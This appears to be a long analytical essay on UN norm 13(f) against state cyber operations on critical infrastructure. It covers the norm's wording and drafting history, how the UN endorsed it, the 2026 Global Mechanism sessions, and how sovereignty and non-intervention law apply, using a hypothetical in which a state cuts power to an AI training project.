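# The UN norm against peacetime cyber operations on critical infrastructure

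## What is the norm, and who has agreed to it?

Norm 13(f) is a United Nations recommendation that states should not use cyber means to damage critical infrastructure or impair its service to the public, where doing so would break their obligations under international law. Critical infrastructure means the systems a state deems vital to its society, such as power, water, health care and telecommunications. Experts from 20 states agreed on the norm in June 2015, and it is named after its place in their report, paragraph 13, item (f).

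The norm is voluntary, although governments often talk about it as if it were law. All UN member states have endorsed the report that contains it, and in 2026 a permanent UN forum began discussing how to put the norm into practice.

The norm's scope also matters for cases that its drafters probably did not have in mind in 2015. No agreement limiting the most powerful AI projects is in force, but suppose that states conclude one, a project breaks it, and another state responds with a cyber operation that cuts the project's electricity. Electricity is a standard example of critical infrastructure, so the state hosting the project would surely invoke the norm. How much that would help depends first on the norm's exact wording, and then on what governments committed themselves to when they endorsed it.

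### The wording

The norm's text comes from the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015). A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is a panel of officials from a limited number of governments. The group said that a state should not carry out or knowingly support "ICT activity contrary to its obligations under international law that intentionally damages ..." or otherwise impairs the infrastructure's use and operation in serving the public.

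ICT stands for information and communications technologies, the UN's term for what most people call cyber. An ICT activity is anything a state does with or to computers and networks. A voluntary norm is a standard of conduct that governments endorse without accepting a legal duty to follow it. A binding rule is one that a state is legally required to follow, either because it has joined a treaty or because the rule belongs to customary law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. An internationally wrongful act is conduct for which a state is legally responsible and which breaches one of its binding obligations. Breaking a voluntary norm is not in itself an internationally wrongful act.

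Paragraph 13 contains eleven norms, lettered (a) to (k). Most encourage states to take positive steps, such as cooperating on security, weighing all the evidence before blaming anyone for an incident, respecting human rights online, reporting software vulnerabilities, and helping a state whose infrastructure is under attack. Only three are plain restraints: norm 13(f); norm 13(k), which protects the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents; and norm 13(c), under which a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts by cyber means.

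The United Nations' later *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) explains what 13(c) involves. A state that knows of such an act on its territory, or receives good-faith notice of one, should take reasonable steps within its capacity to end it. The state is not expected to monitor everything that crosses its networks, and a notice does not by itself make it responsible for the act.

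Under norm 13(g), states should take appropriate measures to protect their own critical infrastructure. The text does not make the restraint required by 13(f) conditional on this protection. A state that has neglected its power grid has fallen short of 13(g), but nothing in 13(f) permits other states to damage the grid as a result.

The language is soft. The experts recommended voluntary norms for states to consider, and they worded each one with "should". They also conceded, in paragraph 14, that developing countries might be unable to implement the norms until they had the capacity.

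The most important sentence for interpreting norm 13(f) is in paragraph 10 of the 2015 report, which says that voluntary norms "do not seek to limit or prohibit" conduct that is otherwise consistent with international law. The report presents this as a consequence of the norms being voluntary, since a text that creates no obligations cannot take away a freedom that the law leaves in place. The 2021 report repeats the sentence in paragraph 15, after stating that norms and existing international law exist alongside each other.

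The 2015 and 2021 paragraphs differ slightly. Both include the statement that norms set standards for responsible behaviour, but only the 2015 paragraph adds that norms let the international community assess what states are doing and what they intend. I would not conclude much from the omission, since the 2021 group also reaffirmed the 2015 report as a whole.

The practical upshot is that a government accused of violating 13(f) has two versions of the same answer. It can point to the words "contrary to its obligations under international law", which this account calls the lawfulness qualifier, or it can point to paragraph 10. Either way, if the operation was lawful, the norm does not stand against it. (Which operations against a power grid are lawful is a separate and harder matter.)

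### Where the wording came from

The idea came from the United States, which in the spring of 2015 was promoting a set of norms for states to observe in peacetime. Secretary of State John Kerry made the case for them in a speech in Seoul in May. The same month Christopher Painter, the State Department's cyber coordinator, set out four of them in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, reproduced his wording before the UN report was published. The first three norms covered critical infrastructure, emergency response teams, and cooperation with other states' investigations. The fourth banned stealing trade secrets for commercial advantage. The United States apparently took only the first three to the UN, and the eleven UN norms of 2015 include nothing on commercial theft.

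The group that received the proposal had members from Belarus, Brazil, China, Colombia, Egypt, Estonia, France, Germany, Ghana, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. It included all five permanent members of the Security Council, but not Ukraine or Iran. A Brazilian diplomat chaired the group, which met four times between July 2014 and June 2015 and reached consensus.

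Painter's draft is close to the final text, which makes the differences easy to see. The report's own summary gives yet another version.

| | American draft, May 2015 | Norm 13(f) | Summary of the 2015 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of activity | Online | ICT | ICT |
| Only if contrary to international law? | No | Yes | No |
| Effect on the infrastructure | Damage, or impaired use | Damage, or impaired use and operation | Damage, or impaired use and operation |
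| Mentions services to the public? | Yes | Yes | No |

The second row is the most important. Painter's draft prohibited damaging critical infrastructure outright, and the experts narrowed it to prohibit only unlawful damage.

Neither the 2015 United Nations report nor the commentary from that summer names a state that wanted the change. In *The 2015 GGE Report*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Grigsby (2015) attributed a different late insertion to Russia, the sentence that accusations against states should be substantiated. An earlier version of his article had attributed it to China, so even people who followed the talks closely could be wrong about who was behind a sentence.

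According to press reports relayed by Just Security, Russia, China, Pakistan, Malaysia and Belarus resisted the American position on how international law applies to cyberspace. James Lewis, the group's rapporteur, described the result as "workaround language". Paragraph 28 is an example. Michele Markoff, the American expert, said that the group had affirmed the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but in that paragraph the experts noted "the inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law", without using the words "self-defence" or "Article 51".

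The lawfulness qualifier similarly refers to obligations under international law without listing any, so governments that disagree about the law can all accept it. That may be why it was included. It may also have been included because any state with serious offensive cyber capabilities, including the United States, had an interest in keeping its lawful options open, above all in wartime. The word "peacetime" does not appear in 13(f), but the qualifier partly makes up for its absence by leaving room for lawful wartime operations. Both explanations are guesses based on states' motives, and both could be true.

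The placement of the qualifier does look deliberate. The American drafts on infrastructure and on emergency teams (now 13(k)) both lacked one, and the experts added it only to the first. Paragraph 10 applies to both, so the legal difference may be small, but somebody evidently cared more about preserving the freedom to act against infrastructure than against emergency teams.

The operative text of the norm is in paragraph 13 of the report, and the 2021 experts reproduced it in full, including the qualifier, when they explained it. The summary on the report's first page can mislead because it contains an unconditional recommendation against damaging or impairing critical infrastructure, with no mention of international law or services to the public. Early press coverage described the norm in much the same terms as the summary.

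### From 20 states to the whole membership

The twenty governments behind the 2015 report could not speak for the whole UN, so the report went to the General Assembly. In resolution 70/237, adopted by consensus, the Assembly called on all member states to let the report guide their use of ICTs. Rupp (2026), in *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, notes that the Assembly also endorsed the other groups' reports, and concludes that the groups' results are universally recognized.

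Between 2019 and 2021 the UN ran both a new GGE with 25 members and the Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), which any member state could join. The OEWG adopted a consensus report in March 2021 that reaffirmed the existing framework, including the norms. The GGE finished in May. Eleven of its members had also been in the 2015 group, so 34 states have had an expert in at least one of those two GGEs.

The 2021 United Nations report is the fullest explanation of the norms that governments have agreed on. It goes further than resolution 70/237 in one respect, by calling on states to refrain from using ICTs in ways that are out of line with the norms. On norm 13(f), it also asks states to adopt policies and laws to ensure that their own cyber activities, where these may affect another state's critical infrastructure, are consistent with the norm and subject to thorough review and oversight. This request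 to governments that conduct cyber operations is more demanding than the general appeals to cooperate that fill much of the report.

A second OEWG ran from 2021 to July 2025 and ended with a consensus report that provided for a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. The General Assembly endorsed the report in resolution 80/16, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes* reports that it did so without a vote on 1 December 2025. The Global Mechanism takes over the eleven norms unchanged.

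Regional backing is easiest to document for Europe. At the Global Mechanism's first full session, in July 2026, the European Union called for implementation of the eleven voluntary norms and for practical work on protecting critical infrastructure, according to the EU diplomatic service's account, *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (EEAS, 2026). The EU also circulated a paper with examples of how it applies the norms.

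UN member states agreed to norm 13(f) by consensus, which means that no state objected strongly enough to stop the text. That is a weaker commitment than 193 governments each signing up to it. The 2015 experts negotiated the wording. Most other governments accepted a resolution that commended the experts' 17-page report to them, and 13(f) is one sentence in that report.

### Endorsement without obligation

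None of these steps changed the norm's legal status. The General Assembly can recommend conduct to member states, but on a matter like this it cannot legislate for them. A resolution that asks states to be guided by voluntary norms leaves those norms voluntary, even when the request is repeated, as it was in 2021 and 2025.

Repetition could in principle turn a voluntary norm like 13(f) into customary law. But custom requires states to act from a belief that the law obliges them, and each time these states endorsed the norms, they said the law does not. Anyone who argues that 13(f) has become binding has to explain why those statements don't rule this out.

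The question matters less because of the qualifier, which limits 13(f) to operations that already breach an obligation under international law. A state that suffers such an operation therefore has a legal complaint without the norm, and would base it on the obligation that the attacker breached, such as the UN Charter's prohibition on the use of force or the rule against intervening in another state's internal affairs.

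This invites the objection that the norm is redundant, which Grigsby raised within weeks of publication. He found it hard to see what the norm clarified, because states define critical infrastructure so differently and so broadly. He also pointed out that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force, is already a norm against disruptive or destructive cyber activity.

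He is right that 13(f) forbids nothing new, but the comparison with Article 2(4) goes too far. Many cyber operations could interrupt a public service without amounting to a use of force, and the qualifier covers breaches of any international obligation. Unlike a general rule of law, the norm also singles out a class of targets and records that rival governments, including China, Russia and the United States, regard unlawful attacks on it as irresponsible. That is of some use to a government trying to rally others after an attack, although it does not help prove that the attack was unlawful.

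Some governments want binding rules instead. In 2015 the experts noted a proposal by China, Russia and four Central Asian states for an international code of conduct, and Russia's expert, Andrey Krutskikh, presented the new norms as a step towards new international law. The 2021 group noted that states might develop additional binding obligations in future, "if appropriate". Russia has since proposed a convention on international information security, which the EU and like-minded states strongly oppose, as Rupp reports.

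The argument came up again in July 2026. The Russian daily Kommersant reported in *Всемирный механизм в действии* ("The Global Mechanism in action") that Russia and some other states insist that new rules be legally binding, while most Western governments, led by the United States, want them to be voluntary. Opponents of a treaty tend to say that the existing framework is sufficient and that states should implement it.

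Copying 13(f) into a treaty would give states no new obligations on critical infrastructure, because the norm covers only operations that already violate international law. To add anything, the drafters would have to drop that qualifier or specify which operations they mean to ban, and the experts of 2015 did neither.

### The Global Mechanism in 2026

Any such change would now have to happen in the Global Mechanism, which is open to all member states. It works in five-year cycles, with a plenary session in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth, and it decides by consensus. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, an analysis from the European cyber diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct, describes this as a de facto veto for every state and argues that the old disagreement over binding rules has simply moved into a permanent venue.

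States could not agree on an agenda at the organisational session of 30 and 31 March 2026, and they argued about who should appoint the people to run the working groups. They adopted an agenda, which also covers the 2027 session, when the first plenary opened on 20 July.

Critical infrastructure figured prominently in the week's accusations. According to Kommersant, China's representative complained of a state that openly talks about using its cyber capabilities to destroy other countries' critical infrastructure, and left little doubt that he meant the United States. Russia's representative accused NATO members of rehearsing operations against Russian infrastructure. EU members accused Russia of aggressive behaviour towards them in cyberspace, and the American delegate named Iran as a threat. These exchanges suggest that governments on all sides expect an accusation about critical infrastructure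 to carry some weight, though they don't show who has respected the norm.

Delegates spent much of the first morning arguing about who could attend. Of the 92 non-governmental organisations that applied to take part in the plenary, 50 faced objections, and Russia alone objected to 43. Under the rules UNODA publishes, one objection is enough to block an applicant, and the objecting state need not give its reasons. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, can then consult for up to three months, but only consensus can override an objection. She approached the eight states concerned, and they did not change their positions.

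In *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) argue that the objections cut governments off from people who run and defend networks, and that poorer states lose most because they have less expertise of their own. Both disclose that they belong to organisations that were among the 50. But governments made much the same complaint in the plenary. Kiribati's delegate said that the excluded organisations were often the partners small states depend on.

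Russia replied, correctly, that it had acted within the agreed rules, and said that the organisations it had blocked engaged in "unfounded political attribution of computer attacks" or in propaganda, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). It also protested that other states had blocked Russian organisations. The EU had objected to one, the security company Positive Technologies, and published its reasons, including the company's links to Russia's Federal Security Service.

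Russia's explanation has implications for norms like 13(f), which no court enforces. A violation has consequences only if somebody establishes who was responsible and says so publicly. Private researchers do much of that work. If they are kept out of the plenary, they can still do it and submit written contributions, but they will be absent when states discuss what the norm requires.

The next meetings are due on 7–11 December 2026, when two thematic groups are to convene for the first time. One will cover specific challenges in cyber security and the other capacity-building, meaning help for states that lack the means to protect themselves. Officials from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands will run the groups. South Korea has suggested that the first group discuss ransomware and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the United Nations transcript.

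States still disagree over whether the 50 organisations may attend the thematic groups. Canada, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and other states hold that the objections apply only to formal sessions and that the thematic groups are informal. China and Iran want the plenary's rules to apply there as well.

The groups can make recommendations, but only the plenary can adopt them. EU Cyber Direct expects modest results from the first cycle, such as a shared understanding of how the existing norms apply to attacks on critical infrastructure, and advises against judging the cycle as a treaty negotiation. Changing the text of 13(f) would require the consent of Russia, China, the United States and every other participating state.

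## Which infrastructure and which acts does the norm cover?

With the text of norm 13(f) unlikely to change, its reach depends on how governments read it. The norm applies to unlawful ICT activity that has one of two effects. Either the activity "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure, or it "otherwise impairs the use and operation" of the infrastructure "to provide services to the public". (Call these the damage clause and the impairment clause.)

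The UN experts explained the norm in paragraphs 42 to 46 of their 2021 report, where they clarified who decides which infrastructure is critical and gave examples. They did not explain how the norm's two clauses relate, which matters for an operation that cuts off electricity without physically damaging anything.

### Who has to be behind the operation

The norm is addressed to states, so a criminal gang that shuts down a water company on its own initiative does not breach 13(f), however much harm it does. The words "knowingly support" cover governments that back such gangs. In *Submission of Australia's independent expert*, a commentary she wrote as a member of the 2019–2021 group, Weaver (2020) reads these words as preventing states from evading the norm by using proxies. The 2015 experts made a similar point about law in paragraph 28 of the United Nations report, which says that states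 must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts.

It is less clear whether the norm covers looser forms of support. According to Weaver, an activity is contrary to a state's obligations only if international law attributes it to that state, which for a private group typically means that the group acted under the state's direction or control. If a government gives a group money and tools but lets it pick its own targets, the group's attack on a power company may not count as the government's act. Providing the money and tools is the government's own act, so the question would be whether that broke an obligation. If a government only tolerates a group operating from its territory, the relevant norm is 13(c), not 13(f).

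The norm covers only "ICT activity." A state that bombs a substation or sends saboteurs to wreck it by hand may well break the law, but it does not breach this norm.

The experts probably meant norm 13(f) to protect only infrastructure in other states, but its text does not specify this. Norms 13(h) and 13(k) both refer to "another State" and 13(f) doesn't, so read literally, it would also cover a government that unlawfully disabled its own country's networks. Kastelic, in *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, paraphrases the norm as protecting infrastructure under a foreign jurisdiction. The 2021 experts likewise wrote of effects "in another State" when they told governments how to implement it.

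### Damage, impairment and intent

Most of the disruption that people worry about falls under the impairment clause. In 2007 a cyber operation stopped Estonians from using online banking, which handled 97% of the country's bank transactions, but Kastelic notes that the country's computer networks suffered no physical damage. A blackout can also happen without physical damage. The CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a legal exercise from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes a hypothetical operation that leaves tens of thousands of households without electricity, many of them for days, without breaking equipment or injuring anyone. This is plainly impairment, but it is "damage" only if that word includes a temporary loss of function, and the experts did not define it.

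The norm sets no minimum level of damage or disruption. The 2021 experts mention infrastructure being "significantly impaired" in paragraph 43, but only to describe how severe the consequences could be, not as a condition. Taken literally, the norm covers an unlawful operation that interrupts supply for ten minutes.

It is less clear whether "intentionally" applies to impairment as well as damage, and whether "services to the public" applies to damage as well as impairment. English grammar allows more than one reading, so the UN's translators had to choose one, and they did not all choose the same one.

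| Version of the 2015 text | "Intentionally" applies to | "Services to the public" applies to | Breach of international law |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (original) | Damage, perhaps also impairment | Impairment, perhaps also damage | Required in every case |
| French | Damage only | Impairment only | Required in every case |
| Spanish | Damage only | Both | Required in every case |
| Russian | Damage only | Impairment only | Can be read as one alternative among three |

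The UN's French, Russian and Spanish translations apply the intent requirement to damage but not to impairment. In the French, the impairment clause has its own "which", so the adverb in the damage clause cannot carry over. The Russian uses an adjective, "intentional damage". However, the summary of the 2015 UN report puts both verbs before a single object ("intentionally damages or otherwise impairs"), so it is natural to read "intentionally" with both. The word "otherwise" also suggests that damage is one way of impairing infrastructure among others, and it would be strange to require intent for one way and not the rest.

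Requiring intent for damage but not for impairment is less strange than it looks. If a state accidentally damages a power station and causes an outage, the impairment clause still covers the outage. The intent requirement would then exclude only accidental damage that interrupts no service, which is sensible to exclude. All three translations also support this reading, so it is probably the better one, although the translations are not independent evidence of what the experts agreed because they were made from an English original.

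The difference matters most for side effects, which electricity networks spread widely. In November 2006, the failure of one element of the German grid caused power shortages in 20 countries and affected about 15 million households, according to Kastelic, although it was not a cyber incident. Suppose a state tries to cut off power to one industrial site and blacks out the neighbouring town by mistake. If impairment requires intent, the state can argue that it did not mean to affect the town. If impairment does not require intent, the mistake is no defence under the norm, but the norm still applies only if the operation was unlawful.

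A state that foresees the town's blackout and goes ahead anyway is a less clear case. The experts used "knowingly" for support and "intentionally" for damage, so they may have meant different things by the two words, and a government could argue that it knew about the side effect without intending it. The 2021 explanation does not rule out that argument, though it would be an unattractive one to make in public.

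### Does damage count if the public loses nothing?

The English phrase "to provide services to the public" directly follows "the use and operation of critical infrastructure" and most naturally describes what the infrastructure is used for. On that reading, the damage clause has no public-service condition. Paragraph 46 of the 2021 report gives this reading some support, because the experts treat effects on another state's critical infrastructure and effects on the delivery of its essential public services as alternatives.

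In the UN's Spanish translation, however, the phrase describes the infrastructure itself as serving the public, and this description applies to both clauses. Others have understood the norm this way without relying on the Spanish. ICT4Peace's *Critical Infrastructure and Offensive Cyber Operations* (2019), an appeal to governments from a Geneva foundation, describes the norm as prohibiting deliberate damage to infrastructure "upon which the public depends". The OEWG's March 2021 report, in the passage that the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, refers to protecting all critical infrastructure that supports essential services to the public.

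If an unlawful cyber operation deliberately wrecks the machinery at a missile factory that a government has listed as critical, the norm covers the operation on the French reading. It does not on the Spanish reading, because the factory sells nothing to the public.

A data centre used only to train AI could be in the same position. If a foreign state deliberately ruined its equipment, the host state could invoke the damage clause on the French reading without showing that anyone outside the building was affected. If the computers only stopped because they lost power, the host state would have to show under either reading that a public service was impaired. A state that wanted to avoid violating the norm would therefore have a reason to interrupt such a site's operation without damaging its hardware.

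The Russian wording in the last column of the table can be misread. It lists activity that contradicts a state's obligations, causes intentional damage "or" otherwise hinders the infrastructure, so a determined reader could conclude that a lawful operation breaches the norm if it causes damage. That reading would reverse the effect of the lawfulness qualifier and contradict paragraph 10, which is also in the Russian text. The French has "and" at the same point. The CCDCOE reads the English as requiring the breach of a separate international obligation, which is surely right.

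### Each state decides what is critical

Under paragraph 44 of the 2021 report, each state decides which infrastructure or sectors within its jurisdiction are critical, following its own priorities and methods of categorisation. The Security Council had already affirmed in resolution 2341, adopted in 2017, that each state determines what constitutes its critical infrastructure. Kastelic notes that there is no internationally agreed definition.

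Some governments define critical infrastructure by its purpose, some by what would happen if it failed, and some by both. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China and Russia, defines it by effects on national security, including the security of individuals and society. Kastelic gives the example of Mauritius, which depends heavily on tourism and might therefore count the infrastructure that supports it as critical.

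Paragraph 45 gives examples, starting with health care, to which the pandemic had drawn attention. The others are energy, power generation, water and sanitation, education, finance, transport, telecommunications and elections. The experts added infrastructure that serves several states, such as the technical systems on which the internet's general availability depends. They wrote that states remain free to designate other infrastructure, and that omitting infrastructure from the list does not condone malicious activity against it.

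A 2015 Just Security article objected that a state could make the norm as wide as it liked. At the time, the United States recognised 16 critical sectors, and its examples for the "commercial facilities" sector included casinos, campgrounds, professional sports leagues and film studios. By that definition, the Iranian hack of the Las Vegas Sands casino company and the North Korean hack of Sony Pictures were both attacks on critical infrastructure, which would surprise many governments. The article urged the experts to agree on an international definition to avoid dangerous confusion.

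States have never agreed on a list of the infrastructure the norm covers. The main reason, according to Weaver, is that some states are reluctant to single out particular categories because this might seem to condone attacks on the others. If a treaty listed hospitals and power stations, a government that had shut down a port could reply that ports were not on the list.

That reply works better against a closed list than against an agreed minimum, a set of sectors that every state recognises and can add to. The experts of 2021 came close to such a minimum with their examples and disclaimer. The objection is also weaker than it seems, because designating something as critical infrastructure does not make hacking it unlawful. A hack of a casino breaches 13(f) only if it violates some other obligation, even if the casino is designated as critical. But a very broad list can weaken an accusation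 of breach, because other governments have less reason to react if a film studio and a regional grid carry the same label.

Norm 13(g) gives states some reason not to label too much infrastructure critical, because it asks them to protect whatever they label that way. Kastelic advises governments to keep to what is truly vital, since a wider definition requires more investment from them and from the companies that run the infrastructure. But a government mainly interested in having a grievance can designate infrastructure as critical now and put off investing in its protection.

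Paragraphs 42 to 46 also do not require a state to publish its designations or to make them before an incident. The experts encourage states to share their categories voluntarily, but lists of particular sites are sensitive, so another state may know that "energy" is critical without knowing whether a given substation is. A government could also designate a site during a dispute about it. Paragraph 44 refers to national priorities and methods of categorisation, so a designation that followed no method and appeared the week after an ultimatum would look contrived, though it would not obviously be invalid.

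None of this matters much for electricity, because a state that attacked a public grid could hardly claim it did not know the grid was critical.

### Are data centres critical infrastructure?

Paragraph 45 does not include data centres among its examples. The norm would still cover those that carry internet traffic or support banks and hospitals, because of the sectors they serve. Several governments treat data centres more broadly as critical infrastructure.

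The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, citing mainly the data they hold, such as health records and financial information. In the European Union, the NIS 2 Directive of 2022, the main EU law on cyber security, lists providers of data centre services under its sectors of high criticality. The United States had no separate sector for data centres when the White House reaffirmed its 16 critical infrastructure sectors in April 2024, but many data centres belong to the information technology or communications sector.

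A site that only trains AI fits some of these categories better than others. The British designation covers data centres as a class, so it would seem to include such a site, but the government's stated reasons barely apply to a building that stores no patient records and serves no customers. The EU directive's recitals exclude data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. A developer training models in its own building might therefore fall outside the category, while one that rents space from a commercial operator would be using a provider inside it.

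Since 2001, American law has defined critical infrastructure by the consequences of losing it, including a debilitating effect on national security or national economic security. A government that regards advanced AI as a strategic asset could easily fit a large training site into that definition.

None of these lists binds the host state in the hypothetical case, so it could designate the AI project's site under paragraph 44 whatever other countries do. Existing practice affects only how plausible the designation looks, and it has looked more plausible since 2024. If the operation caused no damage, the host would find it harder to show that a service to the public was impaired than to designate the site. Depending on how the site gets its power, the host might have a stronger complaint about the electricity supply than about the data centre.

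### Access without disruption

Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to another state's infrastructure so as to be able to disrupt it later. Norm 13(f) does not cover this on the ordinary meaning of its words, because nothing is damaged and no service suffers until somebody uses the access.

The drafting history also suggests that the norm does not cover gaining access alone. In February 2015 James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, warned that foreign actors were "developing access to U.S. critical infrastructure systems" that they could quickly exploit for disruption if their intent became hostile. The CCDCOE cites his warning in a footnote. The American draft of the norm followed three months later and did not mention access, although American officials knew about the practice. Perhaps they thought other governments would never accept a ban, or wanted to keep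 the option for themselves.

The victim of pre-positioning can still base a complaint on related parts of the framework. The 2021 request for review and oversight applies to any state cyber activity that "may impact" another state's critical infrastructure. Access obtained for later disruption fits that description even if the disruption never comes. Under norm 13(i), states should seek to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions, and paragraph 58 of the 2021 report mentions critical infrastructure in that connection. Paragraph 20 encourages states to refrain from cyber activities that can threaten international peace. These are reasonable grounds for a complaint, but they are much vaguer than an accusation that another state cut off the power.

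A victim might also argue that the intruder impaired the service because removing the intruder required taking systems offline. This would stretch the clause, because the victim chose when and how to shut the systems down, but the argument is stronger if the victim had no safe alternative.

It is also hard to prove what an intrusion was for, because spies and saboteurs can leave similar traces. Kastelic quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross on how hard it is to tell how far attackers have got into infrastructure and whether they have left themselves a way to shut it down later. So even if a norm banned pre-positioning, states would still argue about whether a particular intrusion was espionage, as the American accusations against China over the Volt Typhoon campaign show.

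### Peacetime and war

Governments and commentators often call 13(f) a peacetime norm, but the word "peacetime" appears in neither the norm nor the surrounding paragraphs. The closest wording is in the introduction to paragraph 13, where the experts list a "peaceful ICT environment" as one of the aims of all eleven norms.

The norm therefore still applies when a war starts, but the law to which its lawfulness qualifier refers changes. In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) governs how the parties fight. It forbids attacks on civilian objects, but a power station that supplies an army can be a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. A state that lawfully shuts down such a station has not breached 13(f). If it blacks out a city just to make the inhabitants suffer, it violates humanitarian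 law and, on the wording of the norm, also breaches 13(f).

"Peacetime norm" is a fair description of where 13(f) has most effect, but it does not accurately describe the norm's limits. It is also misleading about third countries, because a war between two states does not permit either of them to disrupt the infrastructure of a state that is not taking part.

The 2021 experts noted in paragraph 71 that humanitarian law applies only in situations of armed conflict. They asked for more study of "how and when" its principles apply to the use of ICTs, which leaves the boundary unsettled. A cyber operation between two states already exchanging missiles is part of an armed conflict. It is much less clear whether a cyber operation could start one without any other use of force, particularly if it only interrupts a service.

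In the hypothetical case, the enforcing state and the host state are at peace when the power goes off. The enforcing state could not escape the peacetime rules by arguing that its own operation began an armed conflict. If it did, humanitarian law would restrict how the state fought, but the UN Charter would still determine whether it could use force in the first place. The experts warned in the same paragraph that recalling the principles of humanitarian law "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict".

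## When is a cyber operation against a power grid unlawful?

International law has no rule that specifically prohibits cyber operations against power grids or other critical infrastructure. The CCDCOE draws this conclusion partly because such operations have become frequent and, in most cases, the states in a position to react have not specifically condemned them. The lawfulness qualifier in norm 13(f) therefore refers to general rules that predate the internet.

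In paragraph 26 of the same 2015 report, the experts who wrote the norm listed the main obligations a cyber operation might violate. The list includes sovereign equality, non-intervention in other states' internal affairs, the prohibition on the use of force, and respect for human rights (Gronke and Steinbrecher 2026, *International law*).

Governments' statements are the best evidence of how the rules apply to a blackout. In July 2026 the EU told the Global Mechanism that over 100 states had published positions, individually or collectively (EEAS, *EU Statement*, 2026). The evidence is less varied than that number suggests, because two collective documents cover 82 states, one for the 55 members of the African Union and the other for the 27 members of the EU.

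The CCDCOE's hypothetical blackout is a good test case because it lasts for days but causes no physical damage and hurts nobody. State B's intelligence services cut off power in State A, which B has accused of mistreating a large ethnic minority. Technicians restart the network site by site, and A's government sends out emergency crews and generators. Investigators trace the operation to B only much later.

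### Sovereignty

A state's sovereignty includes exclusive authority over its own territory. Governments agree that sovereignty applies to cyber operations, but some deny that violating it is unlawful in itself, and the rest disagree about how much harm a violation requires.

The British government is the main opponent of the view that sovereignty itself prohibits some cyber operations. In *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a speech she gave as Attorney General in May 2022, Suella Braverman argued that prohibitions on states must be clearly established in law, and that the general concept of sovereignty was not a clear enough basis for any ban on cyber conduct beyond the rule on non-intervention. She also wanted to protect the legitimate activity that crosses borders online millions of times a second. Her view suits a country with offensive cyber forces, which she described in the same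 speech. If she is right, a cyber operation that causes an outage without coercion or force will usually break no rule of international law, and so will not violate norm 13(f).

Most states that have taken a position disagree, as Lawfare noted in its commentary on her speech. The Council of the EU's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024) sets out the shared position of all member states, including France and the Netherlands. It treats a violation of sovereignty as an internationally wrongful act even when it involves neither intervention nor force. Under the declaration, an operation may violate sovereignty if it infringes another state's territorial integrity, or interferes with or usurps inherently governmental functions.

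The declaration does not specify how much harm is necessary, probably because its members disagree. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) places France, Iran and Switzerland among the states that require none. Germany, New Zealand and the United States require some harm, such as physical damage or an equivalent loss of function. According to *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024), most of the experts behind the second *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, also required harmful effects, at least for espionage.

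The African Union took the stricter view in January 2024. Its statement, which the CCDCOE reproduces as *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, says that any unauthorised access by a state to ICT infrastructure on foreign territory is unlawful, however slight the effects. The African governments argued that a minimum threshold of harm would favour the states with the most technical capability. It would, but that is an argument about what the law should be and doesn't show that current law has no threshold.

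The American position is less clear. Opinio Juris lists the United States among the states that recognise a rule but require harm for a breach. However, a 2026 CCDCOE study of NATO members' positions finds some American support for the British view, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a trade-press summary. The study also finds that most allies would probably treat substantial harm on another state's territory as a breach and negligible effects as lawful, and would judge effects in between case by case.

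The outage in State A is one of these intermediate cases, and the CCDCOE calls the sovereignty question controversial. The effects were reversible and nothing was physically destroyed, which weighs against a violation. But the government had to divert people and supplies to deal with the consequences, which took away some of its freedom to run its own affairs. I find the argument for a violation stronger, because having to send generators to citizens for days is more than a technical inconvenience.

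An African government would easily conclude that State B broke the law when it gained access, before anyone lost power. By the same reasoning, pre-positioning is unlawful, even though norm 13(f) does not cover it.

The African Union also holds that an operation may violate a third country's sovereignty if it causes a loss of function there, which is a real possibility where grids cross borders. Under the same position, a state may not exercise enforcement authority on foreign territory in response to unlawful cyber activity coming from there, even if the enforcement does no harm. The text does not mention AI agreements, but a host state could easily argue that the same rule prohibits a power cut meant to enforce one.

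### Intervention in another state's affairs

The International Court of Justice set out a two-part test for unlawful intervention in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The operation must be coercive, and it must bear on a matter that the target state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy.

Whether a blackout is coercive depends on its purpose. If State B wanted to force State A to change how its police treat the minority, the CCDCOE considers the operation coercive, whether or not A gave in. If B only wanted to punish A or test its tools, it was not trying to make A do anything. The facts of the exercise do not establish B's purpose.

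According to the CCDCOE, an operation aimed at ending ethnic discrimination would also target a matter that A has a protected right to decide freely. That is questionable. International law prohibits racial discrimination, so B could reply that A was never free to choose it.

The AI case raises the same problem. The enforcing state would plainly be trying to make the host stop the project, but a host that has promised by treaty not to run such a project is no longer free to decide this, at least in relation to the other parties to the treaty. It is still free to decide how to supply its population with electricity. The host would therefore have a stronger complaint about the blackout than about the interruption to the project, and its complaint would be weaker if only the project lost power.

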